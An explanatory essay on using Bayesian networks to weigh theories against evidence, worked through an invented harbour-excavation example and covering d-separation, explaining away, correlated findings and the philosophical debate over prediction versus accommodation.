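# Bayesian networks for weighing a theory, its predictions and new findings

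## What a Bayesian network is and how a finding changes belief in a theory

A Bayesian network is a diagram of claims joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each claim. One can use the diagram and tables to calculate how new evidence should change the probability of any claim in the network, which is useful when several pieces of evidence bear on one another. The network is named after Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century British clergyman whose theorem on conditional probability is used in the calculation.

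Much of the interest for science lies in cases where a theory implies that something unlikely will turn up, and investigators look and find it. Most people would say the investigators should now believe the theory more, and many would say a lot more, but neither answer gives the amount or what it depends on. Probability theory gives a definite amount once someone supplies three numbers.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

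The example used throughout is invented. A historian suspects that a stretch of farmland, now three kilometres from the sea, was once a harbour. This is the theory, T. If T is true, a trench across the field should cut through a layer of seashells. The discovery of that layer is the finding, F. Before anyone digs, she gives T a probability of 0.1, which is its prior probability, or prior. The probability she gives T after the dig is the posterior.

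The other two numbers concern the finding. P(F | T), where the upright bar reads "given", is the probability of shells if there was a harbour. P(F | not-T) is the probability of shells if there was none. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio. It is also convenient to state the historian's belief as odds, the probability that the theory is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a prior of 0.1 becomes odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' theorem then takes a very simple form:

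posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, written out,

P(T | F) / P(not-T | F) = [P(T) / P(not-T)] × [P(F | T) / P(F | not-T)]

The proof follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(T | F) is P(T and F) divided by P(F), and P(not-T | F) is P(not-T and F) divided by P(F). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(F) and leaves P(T and F) over P(not-T and F). The numerator equals the prior P(T) multiplied by P(F | T), and the denominator equals the prior P(not-T) multiplied by P(F | not-T).

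Suppose the historian puts P(F | T) at 0.9, since a harbour would nearly always leave shells behind, and P(F | not-T) at 0.05, since fields that far inland seldom have any. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 18 gives 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, so the posterior is 2/3.

Suppose she had found broken pottery instead. A harbour would also leave pottery with probability 0.9, but so many old fields contain pottery that its probability without a harbour is 0.6. The ratio is 1.5, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:6, and the posterior is 1/7. Both findings are equally probable if the theory is true, but the first makes the theory more likely true than false, while the pottery barely changes its probability.

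Suppose 100 of 1,000 sites like this one are former harbours. If shells turn up at 90 of the harbours and 45 of the 900 other sites, then 90 of the 135 sites with shells, or two-thirds, were harbours. If pottery also turns up at 90 of the harbours but at 540 of the other sites, then only 90 of the 630 sites with pottery, or one in seven, were harbours.

A finding can raise the probability of a theory and still leave the theory improbable, as the pottery does. Even much stronger evidence can do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example using mortality figures for the United States in 2000. A randomly chosen American had a 0.87% chance of dying that year. Learning that the person was 75 or older has a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favour of death and raises the chance to 8.2%, so the person still very probably survived. The same encyclopedia's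 *Confirmation* (2013) gives the similar example of a positive test for a rare disease. It recounts that philosophers had to restate the distinction repeatedly because people kept confusing two senses of "confirm", raising a theory's probability and making the theory probable.

The posterior also depends on the prior. With a prior of 1%, the shells raise the probability of the harbour only to about 15%; with a prior of 50%, they raise it to 95%. Two historians with these priors would disagree about the harbour before and after the dig, though they could agree that the shells multiply the odds of the harbour by 18. For this reason, many writers on evidence separate the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, from the prior, which each person supplies.

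If the trench is empty, the same theorem applies to the absence of F. An empty trench has probability 0.1 with a harbour and 0.95 without one, so the probability of the theory drops from 10% to about 1.2%. Before the dig, the historian expects to find shells with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by their chances, is 0.135 × 2/3 + 0.865 × 0.0116, or 0.1, the same as the prior. The prior always equals this average, so if finding F would raise the probability of a theory, failing to find F must lower it.

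People do break this rule. The psychologist Robyn Dawes drew attention to a kind of reasoning in child abuse cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on confirmation discusses. A child accuses the father, and a forensic psychiatrist counts the accusation as evidence of guilt. If the child had denied any abuse, the psychiatrist would have counted the denial as evidence of guilt too, reasoning that violence had frightened the child into silence. Either reading might be defensible alone, but they cannot both be right.

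### What "unexpected" means

In the harbour case, the shells were an unexpected finding and the pottery was not, and the two differed only in P(F | not-T). An unexpected finding is therefore one that would be improbable if the theory were false. People use "surprise" more loosely in everyday talk, which can mislead.

Treating "unexpected" as a low overall probability of the finding, P(F), often gives much the same result. If two findings are equally probable given the theory, the one with the lower P(F) supports it more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayes' theorem illustrates this with heart attacks. If severe chest pain and shortness of breath both always accompany a heart attack, the pain is better evidence of one because it is much rarer. But this holds only while P(F | T) stays fixed. The exact order in which 200 shells lie in the trench is extremely improbable, but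 it is no evidence for a harbour if it would be equally improbable without one.

The overall probability of a finding also misleads in the other direction. A historian who is already 90% sure of the harbour expects shells with a probability of about 0.82, so she will hardly be surprised to see them. But the ratio is still 18, so seeing them raises her odds from 9:1 to 162:1.

P(F | not-T), the probability of a shell layer if there was no harbour, is an average over all the other ways things might have been, each weighted by its probability. An average is needed because "there was no harbour" by itself implies nothing definite about shells. Suppose farmers in the region sometimes carted shelly sand from the beach to fertilise their land, and there is a 5% chance that they did so on this field. Without a harbour, the chance of a shell layer is 0.81 if they did and 0.01 if they did not. P(F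 | not-T) is then 0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.05, and about four fifths of it comes from the unlikely case in which farmers spread sand on the field.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that nobody can list every alternative to a deep scientific theory, and that one can almost never calculate the probability of a finding given "none of the theories anyone has thought of". It advises comparing the theories people have formulated and treating each resulting posterior as an upper bound, since an alternative nobody has considered can only lower their probabilities. This seems right, and it means that a likelihood ratio of 18 is only as reliable as the search for other explanations to include in its denominator.

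### The network

The formula is enough for one theory and one finding. Many findings are harder to handle because the probability of each may depend on the others. A Bayesian network represents these dependences.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the method. Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, recalls that it began in the late 1970s as a model of how readers combine expectations about meaning with the marks on the page. Over the 1980s it became a general way for computer programs to reason under uncertainty. Philosophers of science took it up late. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, complained that their field had still done little with it.

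Each claim in the network is a node, which here can be true or false. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly influences the second. The first node is called the parent and the second its child. A node's descendants are its children, their children, and so on. Following the arrows can never lead back to the starting node, so mathematicians call the diagram a directed acyclic graph. Each node also has a table of probabilities. If the node has no parents, the table contains only its prior probability of being true. Otherwise, the table gives the probability that the node is true for each combination of its parents' values.

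In the simplest network for the harbour, an arrow runs from T to F. The table for T contains 0.1, and the table for F contains 0.9 and 0.05. Bovens and Hartmann require only that a theory's test consequence be more probable if the theory is true than if it is false. The theory need not imply the consequence with certainty. This looser standard applies here.

The Markov condition gives the drawing a mathematical meaning. It requires that, given the values of its parents, each node is independent of every node that does not descend from it. A is independent of B given C if learning B does not change the probability of A for someone who already knows C, so that P(A | B, C) = P(A | C).

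The condition saves a great deal of work. Let the harbour theory have three predictions: shells (F1), a stone anchor in a neighbouring field (F2) and the stumps of a timber quay (F3). Four true-or-false claims can combine in 16 ways, and since the 16 probabilities must add up to 1, a full description takes 15 numbers. The rules of probability allow anyone to write the probability of a combination as a chain of factors:

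P(T, F1, F2, F3) = P(T) × P(F1 | T) × P(F2 | T, F1) × P(F3 | T, F1, F2)

Counting the numbers that each factor requires gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, so nothing has changed yet. Now draw the network with one arrow from T to each finding and none between the findings. The only parent of F2 is T, so by the Markov condition F1 drops out of the third factor. F1 and F2 drop out of the fourth in the same way:

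P(T, F1, F2, F3) = P(T) × P(F1 | T) × P(F2 | T) × P(F3 | T)

This takes 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 numbers. With ten predictions, it would take 21 instead of 2,047. In any Bayesian network, the joint probability of all the nodes is the product of each node's probability given its parents.

*Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 1985) gives a psychological reason for drawing a network's arrows before assigning probabilities. People who are reluctant to put a number on a conditional probability can usually say without hesitation whether two things are still related once a third is known.

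To use the network, one computes the product with and without a harbour and compares the results. Suppose the historian finds the shells and the anchor but no trace of a quay and, for simplicity, that each prediction has probability 0.9 if there was a harbour and 0.05 if there was not. The product with a harbour is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0081. Without one, it is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.0021. The odds in favour of a harbour are therefore about 3.8 to 1, which is a probability of about 79%.

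The calculation can also follow the arrows down, from the harbour to the anchor. Before any digging, the probability of an anchor is 0.135. Finding the shells raises the probability of a harbour to 2/3, which raises the probability of an anchor to 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.05, or about 0.62. The finding changes the probabilities of the claims but not the tables.

### Reading independence off the arrows

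In that last example, shells made an anchor more likely even though no arrow joins the two. Whether learning about one node should change our belief about another depends on the paths between them and on what we already know. Any path, however long, is made up of three-node patterns, of which there are only three kinds.

| Pattern | Arrows | The two ends, middle node unknown | The two ends, middle node known |
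|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → B → C | can be dependent | independent |
| Fork | A ← B → C | can be dependent | independent |
| Collider | A → B ← C | independent | can be dependent |

Shells, harbour and anchor form a fork. Finding shells makes an anchor more probable because shells are a sign of a harbour, and a harbour makes an anchor likely. Once someone proves from a medieval charter that there was a harbour, the shells no longer affect the probability of an anchor. The harbour, the shell layer and the excavator's report of the layer form a chain. The report is evidence for the harbour, except to someone who has examined the layer and knows it is there. How strong that evidence is when reports can be wrong is discussed later.

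In a collider, by contrast, the two parents are independent at first but become dependent when we learn about their common child. Learning about a descendant of the child has the same effect, because it gives indirect evidence about the child.

The general rule is called d-separation, where "d" stands for "directional". A path between two nodes is blocked if it contains a chain or fork whose middle node has a known value, or a collider where neither the collider nor any of its descendants has a known value. If every path between the two nodes is blocked, they are independent given the known values. DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears*, an online tutorial adapted from Pearl's book *Causality*, has diagrams where readers can click a node to see the effect of learning its value.

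In Pearl's standard example, the season influences both whether it rains and whether the garden sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each influence whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. One path between rain and the sprinkler is a fork through the season, and the other is a collider at the wet pavement. If someone knows nothing else, the fork is open, and rain is evidence about the sprinkler because it is evidence about the season. Once they know the season, both paths are blocked, and rain is no longer evidence about the sprinkler. If they then slip on the pavement, the collider opens, because slipperiness is a descendant of wetness, and rain becomes relevant to the sprinkler again.

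A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the Markov condition guarantees that variables are independent when all paths between them are blocked, but it does not guarantee that they are dependent when a path is open, because influences along two routes might cancel exactly. The entry adds that a chain and a fork imply the same independences, so testing for independence could not tell them apart, however much data one had on the three variables. A collider implies different independences from the other two, so this test can distinguish it.

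### Explaining away

The collider matters for weighing theories because a finding usually has more than one possible cause. Kim and Pearl gave the classic example in their 1983 paper, *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*. A neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Holmes remembers that an earthquake set it off last time, and as he drives home he hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, so before the call, news of an earthquake would not have changed his belief about a burglary. After the call, the same news makes a burglary less likely because the earthquake accounts for the ringing, an effect called explaining away.

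The fertiliser story weakens the case for the harbour in the same way. It can be added to the network as a node R, "farmers carted shelly sand to this field", with a prior of 0.05 and an arrow to F. No arrow directly joins R and T. As before, without a harbour, shells have probability 0.81 if R is true and 0.01 if it is false. With a harbour, they have probability 0.9 in either case.

The shells alone raise the probability of a harbour from 10% to 67%, and that of the fertiliser story from 5% to 30%. Then the historian finds an old estate ledger that records cartloads of beach sand for this field. Given R, the likelihood ratio of the shells drops from 18 to 0.9/0.81, about 1.1, and the probability of a harbour falls back to 11%. If the ledger had been complete and recorded no such cartloads, the ratio would have been 0.9/0.01 = 90, and the probability of a harbour would have risen to 91%.

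The ledger contains nothing about harbours. It changes their probability only because it changes how unexpected the shells were.

When a collider is opened, learning that one cause is present can also raise the probability of the other. Suppose that two drugs, each harmless alone, often cause a rash when taken together, and that the same rash occasionally appears for other reasons. If a patient has the rash, learning that she took one of the drugs makes it more likely that she took the other. The arrows show only that the two causes have become relevant to each other. The numbers in the probability table determine whether learning about one raises or lowers the probability of the other.

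### Why dependence between findings matters

Suppose the historian has her shells, and the odds on a harbour stand at 2 to 1. She looks for a second finding. How much it adds depends on a likelihood ratio that takes the first into account:

P(F2 | F1, T) / P(F2 | F1, not-T)

If the findings are independent given T, and also given not-T, the second finding's likelihood ratio is the same as it would be without F1. An anchor in the next field might be independent in this way. If its ratio is also 18, the two ratios multiply to 324, which raises the odds on T from 1:9 to 36:1, a probability of about 97%.

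At the other extreme, she digs a second trench one metre from the first and hits the same layer of shells. On its own, this finding would also have a ratio of 18. But given the first trench, it was certain whether or not there was a harbour, so its ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1. In the network, an arrow runs from the first trench to the second, but none runs directly from the theory to the second.

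In an intermediate case, she finds a separate layer of shells half a kilometre away, in another field of the same farm. If there was a harbour, each field has shells with probability 0.9, independently of the other. But if farmers carted sand to one field, they carted it to both, so R is a parent of both findings. Without a harbour, the probability of shells in both fields is therefore 0.05 × 0.81² + 0.95 × 0.01², or about 0.033. Multiplying the probabilities for each field would have given 0.05², or 0.0025. The joint ratio is about 25 instead of 324.

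| Second finding, after the shells | What it adds (ratio) | Odds on a harbour | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor, independent of the shells given T and given not-T | 18 | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| Shells in another field of the same farm | about 1.4 | about 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| Same shell layer, one metre away | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Each of these findings alone multiplies the odds of the theory by 18. Simply multiplying these factors together would give the theory a probability of 97% in all three cases.

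The error in the middle row is easy to make because a network with only T, the two shell findings and an arrow from T to each finding looks reasonable. Its flaw is that "not-T" covers both a world with carted sand and a world without it. If T is false, the two findings are therefore not independent, since one shell layer makes carting more likely, which makes the other layer more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal models lists variables too coarse to screen off their effects from one another among the standard ways for the Markov condition to fail. Adding R to the network fixes the problem, but the historian has to think of R first.

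### Prediction and accommodation

So far it has not mattered whether the historian thought of the harbour before or after the shells turned up. If she inferred the harbour from a medieval tax roll, then had the trench dug and found the shells, the finding is a prediction, because nobody built the theory to fit it. If a farmer ploughed up the shells first and she thought of a harbour to explain them, the finding is an accommodation, because the theory fits it by design.

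Whether a finding is predicted or accommodated depends on how the theory came about, and only indirectly on when the finding was made. If the farmer had ploughed up the shells a century ago, but she had worked from the tax roll alone, the shells would still count as a prediction. How unexpected a finding is is a separate matter. The pottery would have been weak evidence even if she had predicted it, and the shells would be improbable without a harbour even if she had devised the theory to explain them.

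Many scientists and philosophers accept predictivism, the view that a finding supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. The odds form has no term for this difference. Its three numbers concern harbours and shells, and if they are the same in both stories, the posterior is 2/3 in both. Within this arithmetic, a predictivist has to show either that the theory's history changes one of the three numbers or that the network lacks a node, perhaps one for how well the historian reads tax rolls.

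## The view that the timing of evidence is irrelevant

John Stuart Mill, the economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Colin Howson all thought that the calculation should not depend on when a finding was made. On their view, neither the prior nor the likelihood ratio changes because somebody made the finding a year earlier.

The network for this view is a single arrow from T to F. One could add a node D for "the finding came after the theory", but no path would join it to T, so P(T | F, D) would equal P(T | F).

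Howson and Allan Franklin defended the view in 1991 with a story about Dmitri Mendeleev, whose periodic table had gaps where he expected unknown elements. Hudson (2006) recounts it in *Howson on Novel Prediction*. Suppose Mendeleev had worked out the table in private, and other chemists had then discovered the missing elements without knowing of it. He publishes the table and shows that the new elements fit. Later, he reveals that he had the table before anyone found them. Howson and Franklin held that this revelation should make no difference to a chemist, since it concerns neither the table nor the elements.

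Hudson replied that a predictivist can accept this. A predictivist who cares only whether the theorist used the finding can ignore when the elements were discovered, so long as they would have played no part in building Mendeleev's table. The claim that dates are irrelevant is therefore fairly easy to defend. Keynes and Howson went further and denied that using the finding matters in itself.

### Whewell and Mill

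The classic statement of the opposing view is in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* by the philosopher and historian of science William Whewell (1847). He wrote that when a theory correctly predicts facts nobody has yet observed, the agreement "cannot be the work of chance" and must mean that the theory contains a good deal of truth. He thought the evidence was stronger still when a theory devised to explain one class of facts also explained a quite different class, which he called the consilience of inductions. Newton's theory of gravitation, for example, also explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow drift in the direction of the Earth's axis. Whewell knew of no theory with this kind of success that had later proved false.

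In the odds form, Whewell's argument is that P(F | not-T) is very small. That is a good reason to think that F strongly supports T, regardless of when F was discovered. His own example was precession, which astronomers had known about since antiquity. He was impressed that the theory fitted this different class of facts without being adjusted to do so.

Predictions can also succeed by chance if enough people are guessing. Howson (2007), in *Reply to Hudson*, imagines computers that each print a different sequence of ones and zeros, with so many computers that one is certain to match the next 99 tosses of a coin. If there was no chance beforehand that any of the computers had a reliable method, the match is no reason to trust that computer on the next toss.

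Mill answered Whewell scornfully in 1843, writing that successful predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018). He was discussing the wave theory of light, which then held that light travels as waves in the ether, an elastic fluid filling all space. The theory had predicted that two rays of light could meet and produce darkness, and experiment had confirmed it. Mill replied that light was already known to behave like waves in an elastic fluid in many respects, so it was hardly strange that it should do so in one more, and the fluid might still not exist.

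Mill's argument can be drawn as a chain with an arrow from "there is an ether" to "light obeys the laws of waves", and arrows from that second claim to each optical finding. If earlier findings have already made the middle claim certain, another successful prediction does not make the ether any more probable. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept the wave equations. Whewell himself acknowledged that the ancient theory of epicycles, in which planets move on circles carried by other circles, had predicted eclipses correctly while misrepresenting the heavens.

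The argument is weaker when the middle claim, that light obeys the laws of waves, is still in doubt. A new success makes that claim more probable, and therefore the ether too. Mill and Whewell differed mainly over what else could have produced the success. Whewell considered chance, whereas Mill also counted every unknown cause that would behave like waves.

### Keynes's diagnosis

Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He was answering the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that cases cannot support a generalisation they suggested. Peirce pointed out that any collection of objects has some feature in common. To show this, he took the first five poets in a biographical dictionary and found numerical rules that fitted all their ages at death. Keynes also discussed the chemist Lyon Playfair, who noticed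 that the specific gravities of diamond, graphite and charcoal are close to the square, cube and fourth roots of 12, the atomic weight of carbon. Playfair thought other elements probably followed the same pattern.

Keynes agreed that these are bad inferences, but he thought they were bad because they rest on very few instances and have no connection with anything else we know, not because the rule came after the cases. We also know that the ages of poets do not follow such a law. If Peirce had thought of his rule before opening the dictionary, he would still have had only five poets and no reason to expect the rule to hold for a sixth.

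According to Keynes, predictions seem to count for more because people who propose a theory before looking at the data usually have some reason for it. Both that reason and the data then support the theory, while a theory made up to fit the data may have only the data to support it. If the earlier theory was just a guess, proposing it before seeing the data adds no support.

This diagnosis corresponds to a fork. Let G be "there were other grounds for the theory". G makes the theory more probable, and it also makes it more likely that someone proposed the theory in advance, so arrows run from G to both T and D. The date is therefore evidence for the theory only to someone who does not know about G.

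Suppose the harbour theory has a prior probability of 30% if the historian has a document to support it and 2% if she has none. Suppose also that, leaving the shells aside, nine in ten theories proposed before a dig rest on a document, but only two in ten of those proposed afterwards do. The shells have a likelihood ratio of 18, as before. An outsider who knows only that the theory came before the dig should give the harbour a probability of about 87%. If the theory came afterwards, the probability should be about 60%. But once the historian produces a supporting document, her tax roll, the probability is 89% whenever she proposed the theory. If she admits that she had no document, it is 27%, again regardless of timing.

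Keynes applied the same reasoning to the *Nautical Almanac*, which lists the future positions of the sun, moon and planets for use at sea. People said that the daily success of its predictions was the best proof of the laws of dynamics. Keynes thought the proof lay in the great variety of cases that followed from one principle, and that printing the almanac before the observations made no difference.

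### Howson's urn

Some philosophers have gone further than predictivism and held that a finding gives no support to a theory built to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the null support thesis. Ronald Giere defended it by arguing that such a finding could not have refuted the theory, because the theorist would have built a different theory if the finding had been different.

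Howson thought this confused an experiment with its result. The experiment could have had many results, most of which would have contradicted the theory the theorist actually proposed. His counterexample, from *Fitting your theory to the facts* (1990), is an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws a ticket, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats this many times. They then propose that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion among the draws.

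Suppose 300 of 1,000 tickets drawn are black, and the hypothesis is that between 27% and 33% of all the tickets are black. If every proportion was equally probable beforehand, the draws raise the probability of this hypothesis from 6% to about 96%. The data support the hypothesis very strongly, even though it came entirely from them. In Howson's simpler 2007 version, someone empties the urn and counts every ball, and the count entails the hypothesis they build from it.

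The example refutes the null support thesis, but it is a favourable case. Everyone already accepts that there is an urn, that it has a fixed proportion of black tickets and that the draws are random, so the data are needed only to estimate that proportion. In science, the framework that contains the unknown number is often itself in dispute.

(Clark Glymour raised a different problem, that Bayes' theorem seems to allow no support from a finding whose probability is already 1. This is discussed later.)

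### The cost of an adjustable parameter

Howson's second argument covers disputed frameworks. Suppose the historian has established that there was a harbour and now wants to know how it became farmland. Under framework A, a single great storm buried it. From what she knows of other ports, such a storm would have left exactly two metres of silt. Under framework B, a river buried it slowly, and the rate of silting is a free parameter, a number that the framework leaves open. She considers ten rates equally probable. Each would have left a different depth of silt, and only one would have left two metres. She measures the silt and finds two metres.

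In the network, an arrow runs from the framework to the silting rate, and arrows run from both to the depth. No node represents the date of the measurement. If each framework has a prior of 1/2, the probability of the finding is

P(F) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/10 = 11/20

The posterior of A is therefore (1/2)/(11/20) = 10/11, and B is left with 1/11.

| Claim | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| A: one storm | 1/2 | 10/11 |
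| B: slow silting, at any rate | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| B with the one rate that fits | 1/20 | 1/11 |
| B with one of the other nine rates | 9/20 | 0 |

The finding raises the probability of the fitted version of B from 5% to about 9%, so the null support thesis is wrong here too. But the same finding lowers the probability of B as a whole from 50% to 9%. B's flexibility causes this drop, because its probability was spread over ten depths while all of A's was on one. The drop would be the same if a surveyor had measured the silt a century before anyone thought of either framework.

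Framework A and the fitted version of B both imply two metres, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The measurement therefore leaves their odds unchanged at 10 to 1 in favour of A. The fitted version ends up less probable only because its prior probability was lower.

Howson derived a general result for a slightly different case, in which the finding is exactly as probable under the adjustable framework as it is overall. The fitted version then becomes as probable as the whole framework was at first. For example, suppose A and B each have a prior of 5%, other possibilities share the remaining 90%, and the overall probability of two metres is 10%. The finding raises A from 5% to 50% and the fitted version of B from 0.5% to 5%, while B as a whole stays at 5%. If we measure support by the increase in probability, A gains ten times as much as the fitted version of B. Howson concluded that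 there is "a virtue in prediction per se", though a low prior can outweigh it.

Hudson objected that this virtue has little to do with prediction, since it depends on the priors. If B had started out a hundred times as probable as A, its fitted version would have gained more probability than A did. This is a fair objection to measuring support by the increase in probability, but the likelihood ratio between the frameworks is 10 in favour of A whatever their priors. Hudson is still right that this advantage is not a reward for predicting in advance, because it comes from A's having no parameter to adjust.

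The same calculation works for parameters that can take any value in a range. One averages the probability of the data over all the values, weighted by how probable each value was beforehand. Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, uses this average to explain why ad hoc changes, made only to rescue a theory from an awkward fact, tend to make the theory less credible. His main example is Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers could explain the difference with an unseen planet near the sun, but only by choosing the planet's properties to fit, and searches ruled out most of the possibilities. Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure with nothing to adjust. Costa's calculation gives it full credit for this, even though astronomers had known about the discrepancy for decades.

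### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

Horwich's *Probability and Evidence* (2016) suggests why so many people think the date of evidence matters, even if it makes no difference in these examples. Horwich distinguishes four common beliefs: that surprising consequences are especially good evidence, that surviving a severe test is especially good evidence, that ad hoc hypotheses are disreputable, and that predicting a result counts for more than accommodating it. He argues that it is almost wholly mistaken to treat these as one idea, although they are easy to confuse because a theory made to fit known data often looks ad hoc and has not faced a test it could have failed. In his view, ad hocness needs its own explanation, and the belief about prediction is false.

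In the silt example, whether a theory predicted the depth in advance is separate from how strongly the depth supports it. Suppose the historian had guessed the right silting rate before measuring. Her prediction would have succeeded, while most of the other rates would have given a wrong one. But the guess would still have had a prior of 1/20 and a posterior of 1/11, exactly as if she had chosen the rate afterwards. Conversely, framework A passes a severe test even if the depth was in the county records all along, because two metres would have been improbable if A were false.

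### Worrall on what a theory needs

John Worrall, Howson's colleague at the London School of Economics, also rejects the importance of dates, but he puts more weight on whether a finding was used to construct the theory. In 1978 he wrote that findings used in this way don't support the theory. Howson objected that this confuses a framework with its fitted version. A finding that fixes a parameter may support the fitted version without supporting the framework.

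In his later account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Worrall draws much the same distinction. The core of the wave theory, that light is a wave, does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. To find it, a physicist shines the light through two narrow slits and measures the distance between neighbouring bright fringes on a screen. The wavelength is this distance multiplied by the distance between the slits and divided by the distance from the slits to the screen. With slits half a millimetre apart and a screen one metre away, fringes 1.18 millimetres apart give a wavelength of 590 nanometres.

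If the fringes had been further apart, the physicist would have calculated a longer wavelength and kept the wave theory. Their spacing therefore gives only conditional support to the claim "light is a wave, and sodium light has a wavelength of 590 nanometres". It supports this claim only if there are other reasons to believe its core, that light is a wave. The specific claim can never be more probable than the core it contains. The existence of fringes is a separate finding, and it does support the core. Once the wavelength is fixed, the theory also implies what pattern the same light will make through a single slit. If that pattern appears, it supports both the specific claim and the core unconditionally.

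Worrall's best-known example of unconditional support is the white spot. Augustin Fresnel's version of the wave theory implies a bright spot in the centre of the shadow of a small round disc. Waves that pass the edge of the disc travel the same distance to the centre from every side, so they reinforce one another there whatever their wavelength. Experiment confirmed the spot. In Worrall's view, it was strong evidence because it followed from the core of the theory and Fresnel did not need it to arrive at that theory. It would therefore have been equally strong if physicists had known about it beforehand.

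By this standard, even very old findings can count as predictions. Ancient astronomers knew that planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. This motion follows directly from Copernicus's idea that the Earth is a planet that sometimes overtakes other planets or is overtaken by them. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy could produce it only by adding epicycles and adjusting them to fit. Worrall therefore counts the backward motion as unconditional support for Copernicus.

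Worrall (2013), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, maintains that all apparent effects of timing can be explained in this way. Patrick Maher, however, defends the special value of prediction against Howson and Franklin in *Howson and Franklin on Prediction* (1993).

It is less clear whether scientists themselves ignore the timing of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the historian Stephen Brush found that scientists gave no extra credit to new predictions in several episodes, including the bending of starlight that general relativity predicted and the revival of the big bang theory. But Brush concluded that the novelty of Mendeleev's predictions helped his periodic table gain acceptance. Worrall and the chemist and philosopher Eric Scerri dispute this.

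### What the evaluator has to know

These arguments assume that whoever weighs the evidence can see the whole theory, its rivals and the grounds for each prior. Suppose the historian publishes only the fitted version of framework B, in which a river buried the harbour at four millimetres a year for 500 years, and does not mention the other nine rates. A reader who gives this theory and the storm equal priors will still think them equally probable after learning the depth, since both imply two metres. If she had listed all ten rates, the reader would have favoured the storm by 10 to 1.

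This problem is hard to avoid because some hypothesis can always be made to fit known data. Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, quotes Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober's remark that "Accommodation is easy". A published theory seldom comes with a list of the versions its author tried and discarded, so a reader who learns that the historian chose her rate after measuring the silt has reason to suspect that she had other rates to choose from. The date of her choice is then evidence about the prior, though it would be redundant for someone who had seen the full list.

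Some people advised investigators to approach statistics with no theory in mind, because having one would tempt them to "cook" the figures. Keynes replied that this advice has no logical basis and is worth considering only when an investigator's impartiality is in doubt. Readers who cannot check the work themselves may have such doubts quite often.

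## The view that a successful prediction shows the theory was well made

People choosing a financial advisor usually cannot check the advisor's reasoning. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, imagines someone who has inherited a small fortune and must choose between two advisors. Each has a detailed account of what makes prices rise and fall, and both accounts fit the last five years. One advisor gave his account before those five years, and the other gave hers afterwards. Many people would hire the one who was right in advance.

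Weak predictivism defends this preference by treating a successful prediction as a sign of something else that matters, such as the advisor's skill, which is hidden from the client. It gives no weight to timing itself, whereas strong predictivism holds that prediction is better in itself. Both names come from *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober 2004). A network represents the weak view with a node for the hidden quality. Anyone who knew the value of that node could ignore whether the theory had predicted the finding or accommodated it.

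Even weak predictivism makes some philosophers uneasy. Barnes calls predictivism a paradox because it seems obvious in cases like the two advisors, yet it makes a theorist's biography count as evidence. A chemist judging a colleague's theory would have to find out what the colleague knew while devising it, and scientific papers do not always include this. Ordinary people may be less troubled. *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?* reports tentative evidence, from an experiment with a medical scenario, that people favour the doctor whose theory predicted the findings and consider that doctor more reliable.

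### Maher's coin tosses

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, made the argument precise with a coin example. In one version, a subject watches 99 tosses, which look random, then lists the results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. In the other, a subject predicts all 100 results before the first toss, again with heads for the 100th, and the first 99 predictions are correct. The people Maher asked gave heads on the 100th toss a probability of about 1/2 in the first version and nearly 1 in the second.

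Let T be the list of 100 results, E the 99 results so far, and O the claim that E went into building T. Maher's inequality is

P(T | E and not-O) > P(T | E and O)

where both sides take for granted that the subject did propose T. The two subjects propose the same list, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. Since nobody doubts those 99 tosses any longer, the inequality is really about the hundredth.

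To simplify the calculation, suppose there are ten tosses, and that one method in 100 always calls them correctly while the other 99 are guesses that are right half the time. A guessing method gets all ten right with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024, while the reliable method is certain to. Ten correct calls therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1,024 in favour of reliability, which raises the odds from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of about 0.91. Since a reliable method is certain to get the next call right and a guess has a 0.5 chance, the probability that the next call is right is 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5, or about 0.96.

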